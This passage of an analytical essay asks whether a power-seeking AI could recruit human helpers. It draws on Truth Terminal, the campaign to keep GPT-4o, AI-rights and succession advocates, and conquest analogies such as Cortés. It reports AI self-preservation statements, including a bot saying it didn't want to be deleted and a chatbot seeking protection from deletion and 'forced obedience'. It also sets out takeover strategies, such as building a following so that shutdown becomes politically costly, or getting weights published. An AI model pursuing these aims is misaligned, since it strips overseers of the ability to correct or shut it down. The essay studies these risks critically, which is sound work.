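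Ayrey nevertheless told Agnew that the model had "persuaded" him, through humour and by sticking in his mind, to do things on its behalf. Early on, it had written to him that it didn't want him to delete it and that it felt sad when he switched it off. IQ.wiki quotes a post from October 2024 in which he made a similar claim and listed the X account and the tools he built among the results of being persuaded. He also held the money and later helped to set up the foundation.

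Lazar calls Ayrey the bot's proxy, and he is the closest real example of the person in Karnofsky's scenario who holds property for an AI under their own name. But Ayrey told a podcast that he decided to play a gullible researcher whom a language model manipulates into doing what it wants. That makes his behavior hard to use as evidence of manipulation, since he would have acted in much the same way whether or not the model influenced him. He also had good reason to want the project to succeed, because it brought him attention, amusement and cryptocurrency.

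He told Agnew that the model talked like a teenage boy and reasoned like a toddler. If it persuaded him, it did so without much intelligence, by being the kind of thing that he in particular found delightful.

### Why people paid

Andreessen seems to have paid mainly because he was amused. He said on the podcast that he found the posts very funny and had wondered at first whether Ayrey was secretly a comic genius. He asked for evidence, and Ayrey sent logs that convinced him the model really did produce text like this. In the transcript the checking takes months, but less than a month passed between the first post in mid-June and the grant on 9 July. Andreessen said that the grant was in effect a payment to Ayrey, that the bot was not worth investing in, and that he already gave small grants to hackers doing similar experiments. Protos concludes that both men were playing up a joke, which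 fits Andreessen's account fairly well.

Most people who bought GOAT were speculating rather than joining a cause. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* explains the purchases partly by the bot's ability to attract attention. It also mentions that people describe memecoins as "financial nihilism", a bet by buyers who don't expect the coins to be worth anything. On 24 October the exchange Binance began offering a contract that let traders bet up to 75 times their own money on the price of GOAT. At that ratio, a move of 1.3 per cent in the wrong direction wipes out the stake, and the coin fell 17 per cent in one day that week.

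People gave coins to the bot for mixed reasons. Some were fans, but for a trader with a large holding in a new coin, sending a little of it to a popular account was also cheap advertising. The bot had also given people a reason to befriend it by suggesting selling tokens only to those who interacted with it. Squiffs reports that users then "farmed" interactions with it, and lost interest as no token appeared.

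A few people may have believed that Truth Terminal was a being they owed something to, as people sometimes do with other AI characters, but that would explain very little of the money. Buyers did care whether it was an AI. In October somebody took a spelling mistake in a post as proof that a human was writing the posts, and the price plunged. It recovered after Ayrey replied that models of this type make such mistakes because they imitate the text they learned from. This is some of the best evidence in the episode, because the price moved with beliefs about the author while the jokes stayed the same. People were paying for the novelty of an AI that told such jokes, so the same posts from an unknown human comedian would probably have earned much less.

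Novelty helps only the first few personas, and it didn't reliably help even them. Fi's coin failed in the same month, on the same site and with some of the same traders watching. Another persona, Luna (unrelated to the agent that ran Andon Labs' shop), had a coin that attracted buyers. The Block reports that it gained 8 per cent on a day when GOAT fell sharply. But a rise in the price of a coin a bot promotes shows only that traders were buying it, not whether the bot had any money to spend. No later persona has a comparably detailed public record of gifts, sales and people acting for it.

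Thousands of new memecoins appear every day, and almost nobody hears of the ones that fail, so Truth Terminal's success is a poor guide to what another AI could expect if it tried the same thing. An AI that could run many personas at once might need only a few of them to succeed, but they would compete with each other and with every other promoter for the same traders' attention.

### How the story reached people who worry about AI

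Accounts of the episode spread quickly among people concerned with AI risk and became exaggerated. In October an account called AISafetyMemes announced that Andreessen had paid an AI agent to "escape into the wild" and that it had since spawned a coin worth $150 million. The Daily Dot took this to mean that the AI was essentially worth that much. At that valuation, the bot's 1.93 million GOAT would have been worth about $290,000. The "escape" claim has some basis, since Truth Terminal did post fantasies about buying its own servers and living by a stream in a forest, but the grant had no such purpose and went to a wallet that a human controlled.

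On LessWrong, crvr fr presents the episode as a warning shot, an early and fairly harmless failure that ought to alarm people. The post gets the amount of the grant and the order of events right. But it describes the grant as a donation to promote the bot's religion, when the bot had asked for better training and a financial reserve. It also concludes that AI "can successfully manipulate markets". The bot's endorsement did move a price, but manipulation requires pursuing some result, and the traders who talked the bot into the endorsement were the ones with a clear result in mind.

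Yudkowsky and Soares use the case more modestly, citing the followers' gifts to show that software can raise money. Truth Terminal did receive such gifts, and the private sale in January 2025 supports the point better than the GOAT headlines do, because somebody apparently paid real money. But this doesn't show that the software could have spent the money on helpers it chose. In their scenario the AI picks and directs its helpers, while Truth Terminal had to rely on Ayrey to do both.

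### A bot with helpers, or helpers with a bot

On one reading, the episode is a small example of how an AI can recruit people without superhuman social skill. Truth Terminal, a modified version of a free model, reasoned poorly and couldn't plan, yet it attracted a donor, volunteers, a man who held its property for it and, by March 2025, a quarter of a million followers (Pirate Wires, 2025). It never had to hide that it was an AI. It could offer people entertainment and, later, coins that others had given it, whereas a weak AI was expected to have difficulty finding its first recruits because it could offer them only promises.

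On the other reading, people used the bot's persona to make money for themselves, so the episode doesn't show that an AI can raise funds. Ayrey selected the posts and could change the model or switch it off. A stranger created the coin, and traders promoted it through the bot. Ayrey and a committee decided when to sell. The anonymous creator and the earliest buyers could have made far more from GOAT than the peak paper value of the bot's share.

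The two readings accept nearly all of the same facts but differ on whether the bot's output led people to do things they would not otherwise have done. The image tool is the best example that it did, since the output included a request for the tool and Ayrey then built it with the bot's money. But he was already adding tools to the project for fun, and he gave up nothing he valued to build this one. The evidence would be stronger if the output had repeatedly called for a use of the money that Ayrey disliked and he had gone along with it.

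Testing whether people obeyed Truth Terminal would require it to have asked for the same thing consistently, and it didn't. In July 2024 it posted that people must protect it from "tokenisation" and "commodification", while also pitching a token to Andreessen. In October it endorsed a coin that turned its jokes into a commodity. Whether or not anyone made a coin, the outcome would have matched one of its requests, so the coin doesn't show that anyone was obeying it.

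A more capable model could pursue one aim for months and give its helpers instructions they could act on. Observers could then see whether the helpers carried out a dull or costly request, and whether the project survived if the main helper left. Ayrey's foundation could run a version of this test by letting the bot choose whom to hire and what to pay them for, refusing only illegal or dangerous requests. If the staff kept working on projects that earned them nothing beyond their wages, the bot would be an employer. The traders would still be in charge if the staff quietly dropped whatever didn't raise the price of the coins.

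## Whether people will serve an AI out of attachment or belief

Someone who loves an AI, or thinks its cause is just, might keep working for it even if they earned nothing. That would be very useful to a weak AI, which has no money and can't give people much reason to trust its promises. But affection helps a power-seeking AI only if people act on it and do what the AI wants, which may differ from what they want for it. People have already campaigned to save an AI model, spread an AI character's writings, and argued that AIs deserve rights or should one day replace us, which gives some evidence of how far they will go.

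### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and many users came to think of it as a friend. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from most users without warning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes the reaction. Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions and complaints, and one student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

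On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time the users were better organised. More than 21,000 people signed a petition, according to Small (2026). In *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement described handwritten letters posted to San Francisco, asked US regulators to investigate and threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions. Xu (2026) and a co-author prepared a report for the justice departments of California and Delaware. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that others planned to protest outside OpenAI's offices, but it is unclear how many people turned up. OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

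The campaign may have succeeded the first time because OpenAI lost little by giving in. By 2026 OpenAI had made its newer models warmer in response to the complaints, and few people still chose GPT-4o. OpenAI also had stronger reasons to remove it. Small mentions several wrongful-death lawsuits that name the model, and OODA Loop summarises a news report that OpenAI had struggled to contain its potential for harm.

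OpenAI said that 0.1 per cent of its users still used GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, takes this to mean about 100,000 people. The campaigners object that OpenAI calculated this percentage from some 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and couldn't choose GPT-4o. On that base, 0.1 per cent would be 800,000 people.

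Far fewer people campaigned. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, but they came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. Wu left out replies and reposts, so some quieter supporters are missing.

Many of them were attached to the model, but they were also annoyed customers. Lai and a second researcher read 1,482 English posts from the first nine days and found attachment in about 27 per cent and dependence on the model for work in 13 per cent. Wu used a language model to sort the larger collection. In 46 per cent of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, and in 42 per cent they wanted access to the model. Only 12 per cent contained a claim about rights and welfare, a category that includes both users' and AIs' rights. If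 the sorting is accurate, users therefore argued that AIs have rights in at most about 6 per cent of all the readable posts. Wu has so far checked the sorting only for the reasons people gave, on a sample of 200 posts.

Lai compared the wording of posts by people who were already using the movement's hashtag, and found that complaints about lost choice often came with talk of rights. Lai called this an association. The press release cites the study as proof that people are twice as likely to join such a movement when a company takes away their choice, but the study can't show that because it only included people already using the hashtag.

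The campaign demand most relevant to takeover was that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable computers could use to run the model. Once copies had spread, OpenAI could never have switched GPT-4o off everywhere. Few demands would be more useful to a power-seeking AI. The demand was prominent in the press release but rare among the posts. Wu found that 976 posts, or 1.7 per cent of the readable ones, asked for long-term preservation or independent use of any kind. Some users built their own versions of GPT-4o, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that these relied on OpenAI's interface for developers, which the company could also close.

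Nobody has produced evidence that GPT-4o planned the campaign. It was so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew one update in April 2025 for flattering people, and a model that people like can gain defenders even if it does nothing to recruit them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that this is a safety problem in itself, because attached users will oppose retiring a model that should be retired. That seems right, and it would hold even if the model had no goals.

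The campaigners also claim that after the January announcement OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to describe the change to its users as positive, safe and beneficial. If so, the people who kept protesting to save the model did so out of devotion to it and against its advice.

People have mourned other models besides GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a mock funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in San Francisco in the summer of 2025, and *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on a Google forum, makes similar complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro. But loyalty to one model is of little use to another. Many of GPT-4o's admirers intensely disliked GPT-5, even though the same company made both.

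### Characters that users spread

Some people have gone from enjoying a chatbot's company to publishing on its behalf. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked by hand through "hundreds if not thousands" of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and describes a pattern that took off in April 2025. A user, nearly always of GPT-4o, announces that their AI has awakened and introduces it to online groups with a long manifesto the AI wrote. The user's earlier interests disappear from the account, and before long the AI is writing most of the posts. Lopez calls these AI characters "Spiral Personas" because they constantly write about spirals as a symbol of consciousness and unity.

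The users put considerable time into this. They shared prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots, and saved descriptions of their own chatbot's character so that it could reappear on another company's model. They founded discussion groups and websites, and many campaigned for AI rights. Some copied messages back and forth between two AIs, in one case in an encoding that the humans probably weren't reading. A few posted plans for a successor to civilisation, which Lopez considers "very silly" so far.

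This is the closest thing on record to an AI recruiting people through belief. Lopez says that most of these users were not people who would normally start such a project, whereas the creator of Truth Terminal had decided in advance to play along with his bot. If she is right, the conversations changed what these users did.

Lopez's evidence can't establish how often this happened. She doesn't say how many cases she found or how many accounts she rejected, so the total could be a few hundred people or many thousands. It's also hard to tell from public posts what users believe, particularly when an AI wrote the posts, and some users may have been playing a game. Lopez saw few complete conversations, so in most cases we can't check who first suggested the project. She names heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group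 of similar people who used GPT-4o and were unaffected.

In one small test, she tried a few of the shared prompts on GPT-5, and about half produced a character of the right kind. This supports her claim that the prompts work on models, but the test did not measure how well the characters work on people.

A commenter on the essay objected to the comparison with parasites. The commenter argued that users who believe a sentient being is in distress will naturally post its messages, and called this "misguided altruism". Explaining their behaviour without their beliefs, in the commenter's view, would be like describing Christianity as a text that gets people to copy it, without saying what Christians believe. Lopez replied that altruism and curiosity explain much of the behaviour, but that the AIs had also inflated the users' sense of their own importance. In her view, a parasite needn't intend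 anything, and its host may be happy.

Lopez takes seriously the possibility that the personas were pursuing their own aims, but she thinks the pattern most likely arose without a plan. The similarity between the personas is weak evidence of a plan, because people who talk to copies of the same model about the same subjects will tend to get similar text, and will then find each other online.

*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, considers what the parasite comparison would predict. For recruitment, the important prediction is how long users stay. Lopez found that the activity declined noticeably from August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and that people often broke away after the AI told them too blatant a lie. Many of these volunteers seem to have stayed enthusiastic for only months, and they were asked for little except posts.

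### People who want rights for AIs

Other people support AIs on principle, many of them without any particular attachment to a chatbot. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo with several colleagues, argues there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or matter morally for other reasons. They don't claim current systems are conscious, but they want companies to acknowledge the question, look for evidence and prepare policies. We have often been wrong about which beings can suffer, and it would be reckless to create millions of AI systems without checking whether they can.

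None of this implies that people would help an AI take power. Most people who support laws against cruelty to animals don't want animals to govern them, and children have many rights but can't vote. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 38 per cent of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69 per cent supported a ban on developing it, so at least 7 per cent must have supported both.

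An AI had a part in founding at least one advocacy group. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, had started the United Foundation of AI Rights after long conversations with a ChatGPT character called Maya. The chatbot appeared to encourage the idea and helped choose the name. Samadi said that three humans and seven AIs led the group, which is tiny and open about its aims. Maya told the newspaper that it wanted to protect beings like itself from "deletion, denial and forced obedience".

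Those demands do affect control, because an AI that nobody may delete or command is one that nobody can correct. Someone campaigning sincerely for its welfare could also be removing the main safeguards against it. Not every protection has this effect. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it still retires those models from use, and a model in storage can't act.

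In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for letting AIs own property and enforce contracts, because an AI with these rights would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. These rights would help solve the commitment problem between people and AIs, but they would also let a power-seeking AI hold servers and pay staff without needing a human partner to sign for them. Which effect would be larger is an open question, and people who disagree about it can care equally about preventing a takeover.

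Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sees danger in the movement as a whole. In an August 2025 essay, he warned that many people will demand rights and even citizenship for AIs that merely seem conscious. He may be right that people will make such demands for systems that feel nothing. That is a reason to find out which systems have feelings, but worrying about the answer doesn't make someone an AI's recruit.

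### People who want AIs to succeed us

A smaller number of people believe that AIs should eventually take over from humanity. The idea is older than chatbots, so people can come to it without an AI persuading them. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in 1988, and later wrote that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

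Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, is the best-known living defender of a similar view. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he said that we should prepare for succession and not resist it. Two years later, he told Dwarkesh Patel that humanity has no single authority that could agree on a different course, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that control will pass to AIs or to humans enhanced by them, and he encourages people to regard these successors with pride, as a kind of offspring.

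The final step is open to dispute, since the most intelligent people don't usually run countries. Even someone who accepts it, and so predicts that AIs will gain power, may not be willing to help a particular AI seize it. Sutton told Patel that we should want any change to be voluntary and not imposed on people, which a takeover opposed by most people would not be.

Daniel Faggella, a writer who organises events on the subject, also attaches conditions. He wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. He argues that companies are rushing and could easily build an unworthy one, and he favours international governance to prevent that. About 100 people came to a symposium he held in San Francisco in June 2025.

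Others are less demanding. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, has no special allegiance to biological life, according to one of its founding texts. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital minds. If someone with such views worked at an AI company and came to believe that one of its systems was humanity's rightful successor, the AI might gain a knowing recruit with valuable access without offering anything in return. No such case is on record. The AI would also have to persuade that person that it was a better successor than the next model, which might be only a few months away.

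### How common the attachment is

Attachment to AIs is far more widespread than any of these beliefs. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and about two thirds had asked it for advice. Most were not infatuated with it. In most countries, people with AI friends most often rated the relationship as medium, though almost half of those in Australia rated it highly, compared with 12 per cent in Poland. Around 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

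Adults do this too. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 per cent of US adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with AI. A third of those, or about 9 per cent of the total, consider the AI a friend. Of the companion users, 11 per cent had used the AI to help them think about how to vote (Elon University, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*). They raised the question themselves, and the survey doesn't show that the AI changed anyone's vote.

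The Gallup survey covers friendship and well-being. It doesn't measure whether anyone would do an AI a favour, whether an AI had ever asked for one, or whether people would stay loyal to an AI if its maker changed it. People who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led them to the AI or the other way round.

A survey of this size would probably also miss the people who matter most to a recruiter, so lukewarm average ratings don't rule out a few fanatics. Suppose 1 in 100,000 companion users would commit a crime for their AI. There would be 1,000 such people among 100 million users, but the chance that Gallup's sample of about 5,300 companion users included even one of them is about 5 per cent. The rate is invented, and the true one may be zero.

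### From fondness to crime

For affection to give an AI useful recruits, some of the people who feel it must speak up for the AI, some of those must make sacrifices for it, and a few may have to break the law. The surveys show that the affection exists. The GPT-4o campaign and Lopez's cases show that thousands of people will speak up in public, which takes time and is sometimes embarrassing. Even the threatened cancellation strike would have required no financial sacrifice, since it would have saved its participants money.

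Real sacrifices are much rarer. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was a person. He said that LaMDA had asked him for a lawyer, so he invited one to his house to talk to it. He also published their conversations and passed documents to a US senator's office. Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Lemoine was an insider who knowingly gave up a well-paid job after an AI asked for his help, and LaMDA had no more than ordinary social skill. But models of that kind readily went along with whatever their questioners suggested, so it is hard to say whose idea the lawyer was. Lemoine mainly wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and he did not try to put it in charge of anything.

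The evidence of crime is even weaker. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025), a machine-generated summary of a technology programme, says that GPT-4o users sent threatening messages to OpenAI employees, and that many complaints looked AI-written. It mentions no arrests, and an angry message is still the user's own even if a chatbot helped draft it.

Two cases of actual violence are better documented. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI girlfriend on the app Replika, and it had responded warmly when he told it his plan. A judge found that he had been psychotic and sentenced him to nine years. In April 2025, a Florida man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder came to believe that OpenAI had killed Juliet,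 an entity he had fallen in love with through ChatGPT. According to the New York Times, he talked of revenge on the company's executives, and police shot him dead when he ran at them with a knife.

These cases show that a chatbot can encourage someone who is already dangerous, and that a person can become violent over an AI. Neither man was carrying out an AI's project. Chail wanted revenge for a massacre by British troops in India in 1919, and no one has described any plan of Juliet's. Both men were severely ill, and people that ill would be unreliable helpers as well as victims. I know of no case in which someone broke the law because an AI with a consistent aim of its own asked them to.

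But crime may not be necessary. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a speculative essay, argues that an AI which could influence beliefs but couldn't yet safely seize anything would do best to build a following first. If enough voters and customers would be upset to lose it, switching it off would become politically difficult, and its supporters would only have to complain. They would divide any opposition to the AI without seeing themselves as on its side. The essay concedes that no explicit movement had yet formed around a particular AI. The campaign to keep GPT-4o comes close, and it delayed that one model's retirement by about six months.

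## What history shows about gaining power through other people

Some humans have achieved far more through their followers than a six-month delay to a model's retirement. People who compare that history with AI most often cite two conquests. Between 1519 and 1521, a few hundred Spaniards under Hernán Cortés helped bring down the Aztec empire in Mexico. From 1757, a British trading company gradually took control of most of India. Local people did most of the fighting in both cases, and the newcomers had only human social skill.

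### An argument from three conquerors

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the effects of AI, brought the comparison into the debate in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He was answering people who thought that an AI with few resources could win only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. Besides Cortés, he discusses Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean from 1506 onward, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

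Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese all had better weapons or ships than their opponents, but Kokotajlo doubts that this was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He credits the conquerors with a modest advantage in "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which came from experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports in Africa for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing about what had happened in Mexico. On this view, to gain power this way, an AI would only need about the same advantage in cunning over its enemies as Cortés had over his.

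In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo describes conquest as mainly diplomacy. A conqueror gets people to obey by defeating some rivals and looking like a better choice than the others. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so he can start small. Shulman uses the same example in his interview with Patel and calls the Spaniards a "Schelling point" for groups that already resented the Aztecs. A Schelling point is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

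Kokotajlo said he wasn't a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. Historians who have studied them give the allies a much larger role than he did.

### What the allies wanted

The Aztec empire was an alliance of three city-states that taxed the towns around them. The strongest was Tenochtitlan, on an island where Mexico City now stands. The historian Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press) that fewer than 1 per cent of the attackers were Spanish when the city fell in August 1521. About 1,000 Spaniards were present at the end, so his figure implies an army of more than 100,000. Kokotajlo estimates that there were 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors.

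Cortés's first allies were the Totonacs, who lived near the coast and wanted to get rid of Aztec tax collectors. They supplied scouts and told him about Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the empire for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards for about 20 days before agreeing to a truce, and then added 10,000 to 20,000 warriors to Cortés's force of roughly 500, according to Learn, in *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. They also gave the Spaniards food, and a place to recover after the people of Tenochtitlan drove them out in 1520. Tlaxcala's rulers offered their daughters in marriage to seal the alliance, according to the University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*.

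Eloquence seems to have played little part in how Cortés won over the Tlaxcalans. In a letter included in a teaching collection by Fitch (2004), Cortés describes the Tlaxcalan general arriving with about 50 leading men to ask for friendship, after his side had fought as hard as it could by day and night. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) attributes their decision to Cortés's burning of more than ten of their villages, one of which had over 3,000 houses. The Tlaxcalans already had one powerful enemy and couldn't risk having another.

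Texcoco was a more surprising ally, because it was one of the three cities that ran the empire. Ixtlilxochitl, a prince there, had lost a struggle for the throne to a candidate backed by Tenochtitlan, and he sided with the Spaniards. Texcoco stood on the lake around Tenochtitlan, and Cortés launched 13 ships from there. Cortés gained his most useful ally through a quarrel within the enemy's leadership that he had not started.

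These allies' support for Cortés depended heavily on who seemed to be winning. In late June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them on top of the main temple. Restall writes that tens of thousands of allied warriors went home, then returned in July when the defenders were starving and losing ground. This fits Kokotajlo's account of how victories bring allies, but it also means that a recruiter can lose much of an army after one defeat.

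### Cortés and his interpreters

Cortés could not speak directly to any of these allies. At first he spoke Spanish to Gerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard who had lived among the Maya for years. Aguilar translated the message into Maya for Malintzin, a young woman who then translated it into Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs and Tlaxcalans. She had been a slave, and the Maya had handed her over to Cortés along with other women. She knew the formal Nahuatl of diplomacy, so some of the skill people credit to Cortés must have been hers.

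Cortés had almost no way to check what his interpreter, Malintzin, said, and a mistranslation at Tlaxcala could have gotten all the Spaniards killed. This was an extreme principal-agent problem, but Malintzin had few alternatives to serving him. The Spaniards held her captive, and her own side had already given her away. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that relying on one interpreter may have protected the Spaniards, because nobody could privately approach the unhappy ones.

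Malintzin translated for Cortés, and she and the Totonacs also told him who hated whom. In Learn's article, the archaeologist David Carballo says that Native peoples were coaching Cortés "all the time". An AI that speaks every language would not need a translator, and it could learn a lot about current feuds from the news, but it would still need insiders to tell it about the rest.

Historians also doubt the most famous example of Cortés's cunning. He claimed that he took the emperor Moctezuma prisoner soon after reaching Tenochtitlan in November 1519 and ruled the empire through him for months. Kokotajlo repeats this claim. Townsend finds it hard to believe that 500 men could have done this while depending on a city of 250,000 people for food. She thinks Cortés probably arrested Moctezuma only in April 1520, when a second Spanish force landed with orders to arrest Cortés.

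Cortés had a good reason to move the date, because his expedition was illegal and the king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or were won in a just war. If Moctezuma had already sworn allegiance, the later uprising was a rebellion and Cortés was putting it down for the crown. So part of the evidence for his skill at manipulating Aztecs comes from a letter he wrote to get the king to treat his conquest as legal.

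### Weapons, smallpox and old quarrels

Townsend thinks the Spaniards won because of their technology, in which she includes ships, navigation, horses and steel armour as well as guns. Cortés fought for several weeks in the open country around Tenochtitlan in 1521 before any of his men died. She accepts that without allies the Spaniards would have starved or lost to greater numbers, but argues that their technology kept the allies on their side. Local leaders could see that their towns wouldn't survive repeated attacks, and that ships could bring more Spaniards. She believes that if Cortés had failed, a later expedition would have succeeded.

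Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards' technological advantage was smaller than that. In the discussion after his talk, he pointed out that many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. After more reading, he ranked horses as the most important technology and thought the ships on the lake might have been essential.

The main objection to Kokotajlo's essay was that it underestimated disease. Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, argued that smallpox destroyed the American empires and the Spaniards mostly took advantage of the collapse. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 per cent, they would still have been far stronger than the invaders. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people hardly functions, because nobody knows who is in command. Barnett is right that strength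 doesn't fall in proportion to population. But the 90 per cent figure includes deaths from epidemics over many later decades, and an estimate quoted in the same discussion was that disease killed around 40 per cent of the Aztecs.

Disease is also a poor explanation for the alliances, because smallpox arrived in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés, months after the Tlaxcalans had joined him. It then killed Moctezuma's successor and weakened the defenders during the siege, though it killed many Tlaxcalans too. Kokotajlo briefly added a caveat about times of "chaos & disruption" to his conclusion, then withdrew it after reading three history books. He put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at more than 10 per cent and possibly more than 50, so even by his estimate Barnett could well be right.

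One of those books was William Prescott's nineteenth-century history. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books that try to get away from Prescott's kind of story. Dyck calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. The new books focus instead on how various groups came together, each for its own reasons, and put much less weight on technology and disease.

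These accounts are compatible. Horses, steel and ships made the Spaniards valuable allies, and old quarrels led local people to fight alongside them. Being foreign may also have helped the Spaniards. Texcoco would have had good reason to fear Kokotajlo's 500 well-equipped local warriors if they had come from Tlaxcala, but the Spaniards didn't belong to either city.

### The allies' side of the bargain

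In Restall's account, as Kirkus Reviews summarizes it, the leaders of Native states had been waiting for a chance to rise against Moctezuma, and they took Tenochtitlan more than the Spaniards did. That makes Cortés look less like a recruiter and more like a mercenary captain who arrived at a convenient moment.

The allies also misunderstood what the alliance would bring them. In Mexico, a victorious city usually taxed the losers and otherwise left them alone. Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that this custom led the allies to expect a different outcome from the one they got. Spain wanted to control its subjects' religion, economy and politics. Still, the allies had some reason to make the bet. After the siege there were about 1,000 Spaniards in a country of millions, and Restall thinks Texcoco and Tlaxcala were the cities best placed to take over the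 region. Spanish control took decades to establish, as more Spaniards arrived and epidemics killed much of the Native population.

Tlaxcala did fairly well. It kept some self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, and its soldiers joined Spanish campaigns as far away as the Philippines. But it still owed tribute. *Una comunicación en náhuatl sobre tributos* examines a 1546 letter in which Tlaxcala's leaders discuss delivering maize as tribute, and for almost two centuries its council kept petitioning for relief.

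Huejotzingo, another ally, fared worse. With Cortés's support, it sued Spanish administrators over the excessive taxes they had collected in 1529 and 1530. According to *Huexotzinco Codex, 1531*, the king ordered the return of two thirds of what they had taken in 1538. But in 1560 the Council of Huejotzingo's *Letter to the King of Spain* complained that officials had raised the town's tribute from about 2,000 pesos to 14,800. The councillors reminded the king that they had fed the Spaniards, carried the wounded on their backs and supplied wood and pitch for the ships. They also said that the Tlaxcalans had fought badly, but their appeal failed.

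Both cities exaggerated their early loyalty because it was the only claim they had left. Tlaxcala's official history shows its people greeting Cortés with turkeys at a place where they fought him. Shulman told Patel that the conquerors gradually subjugated all their allies. That is true over the long run, but Tlaxcala kept some privileges for generations, and nobody in 1519 could have offered it a safe alternative. A state that accepts help from an AI might reason the same way. It should worry more about how fast the AI's numbers could grow afterwards than about how strong the AI is when they make the deal, since copying software is much quicker than shipping soldiers across the Atlantic.

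### A company that hired its army

The East India Company depended more on wages. London merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and for its first 150 years it governed little more than a few ports. Its rise to power began in Bengal, the richest province of the declining Mughal empire, where it quarrelled with the nawab, or ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah.

Several powerful people in Bengal also wanted to get rid of the nawab. They included the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who handled much of the province's money, and Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's senior commanders. They and the Company agreed to put Mir Jafar on the throne. At the Battle of Plassey in June 1757, Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, some 2,000 of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000. Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the fighting, and Clive won with few losses. The new nawab owed his backers large sums. The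 Company gained about £2.5 million, and Clive received £234,000.

Many historians think the plot started at the nawab's court. If so, the bankers were using the Company as a hired army, much as the Tlaxcalans had used Cortés. The bankers' power didn't last, because the Company soon took over the revenues they had managed. It also replaced Mir Jafar after three years, when he couldn't pay everything he had promised.

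One of the go-betweens, a merchant called Omichund, threatened to reveal the plot unless he received a share of the treasure. Clive prepared two treaties, a false one on red paper that promised Omichund his money and a real one that left him out. When an admiral refused to sign the false treaty, Clive had someone forge the admiral's signature. A recruit who knows about a plot can blackmail his recruiter, but in this case an ordinary fraud was enough to keep him quiet until he was no longer dangerous.

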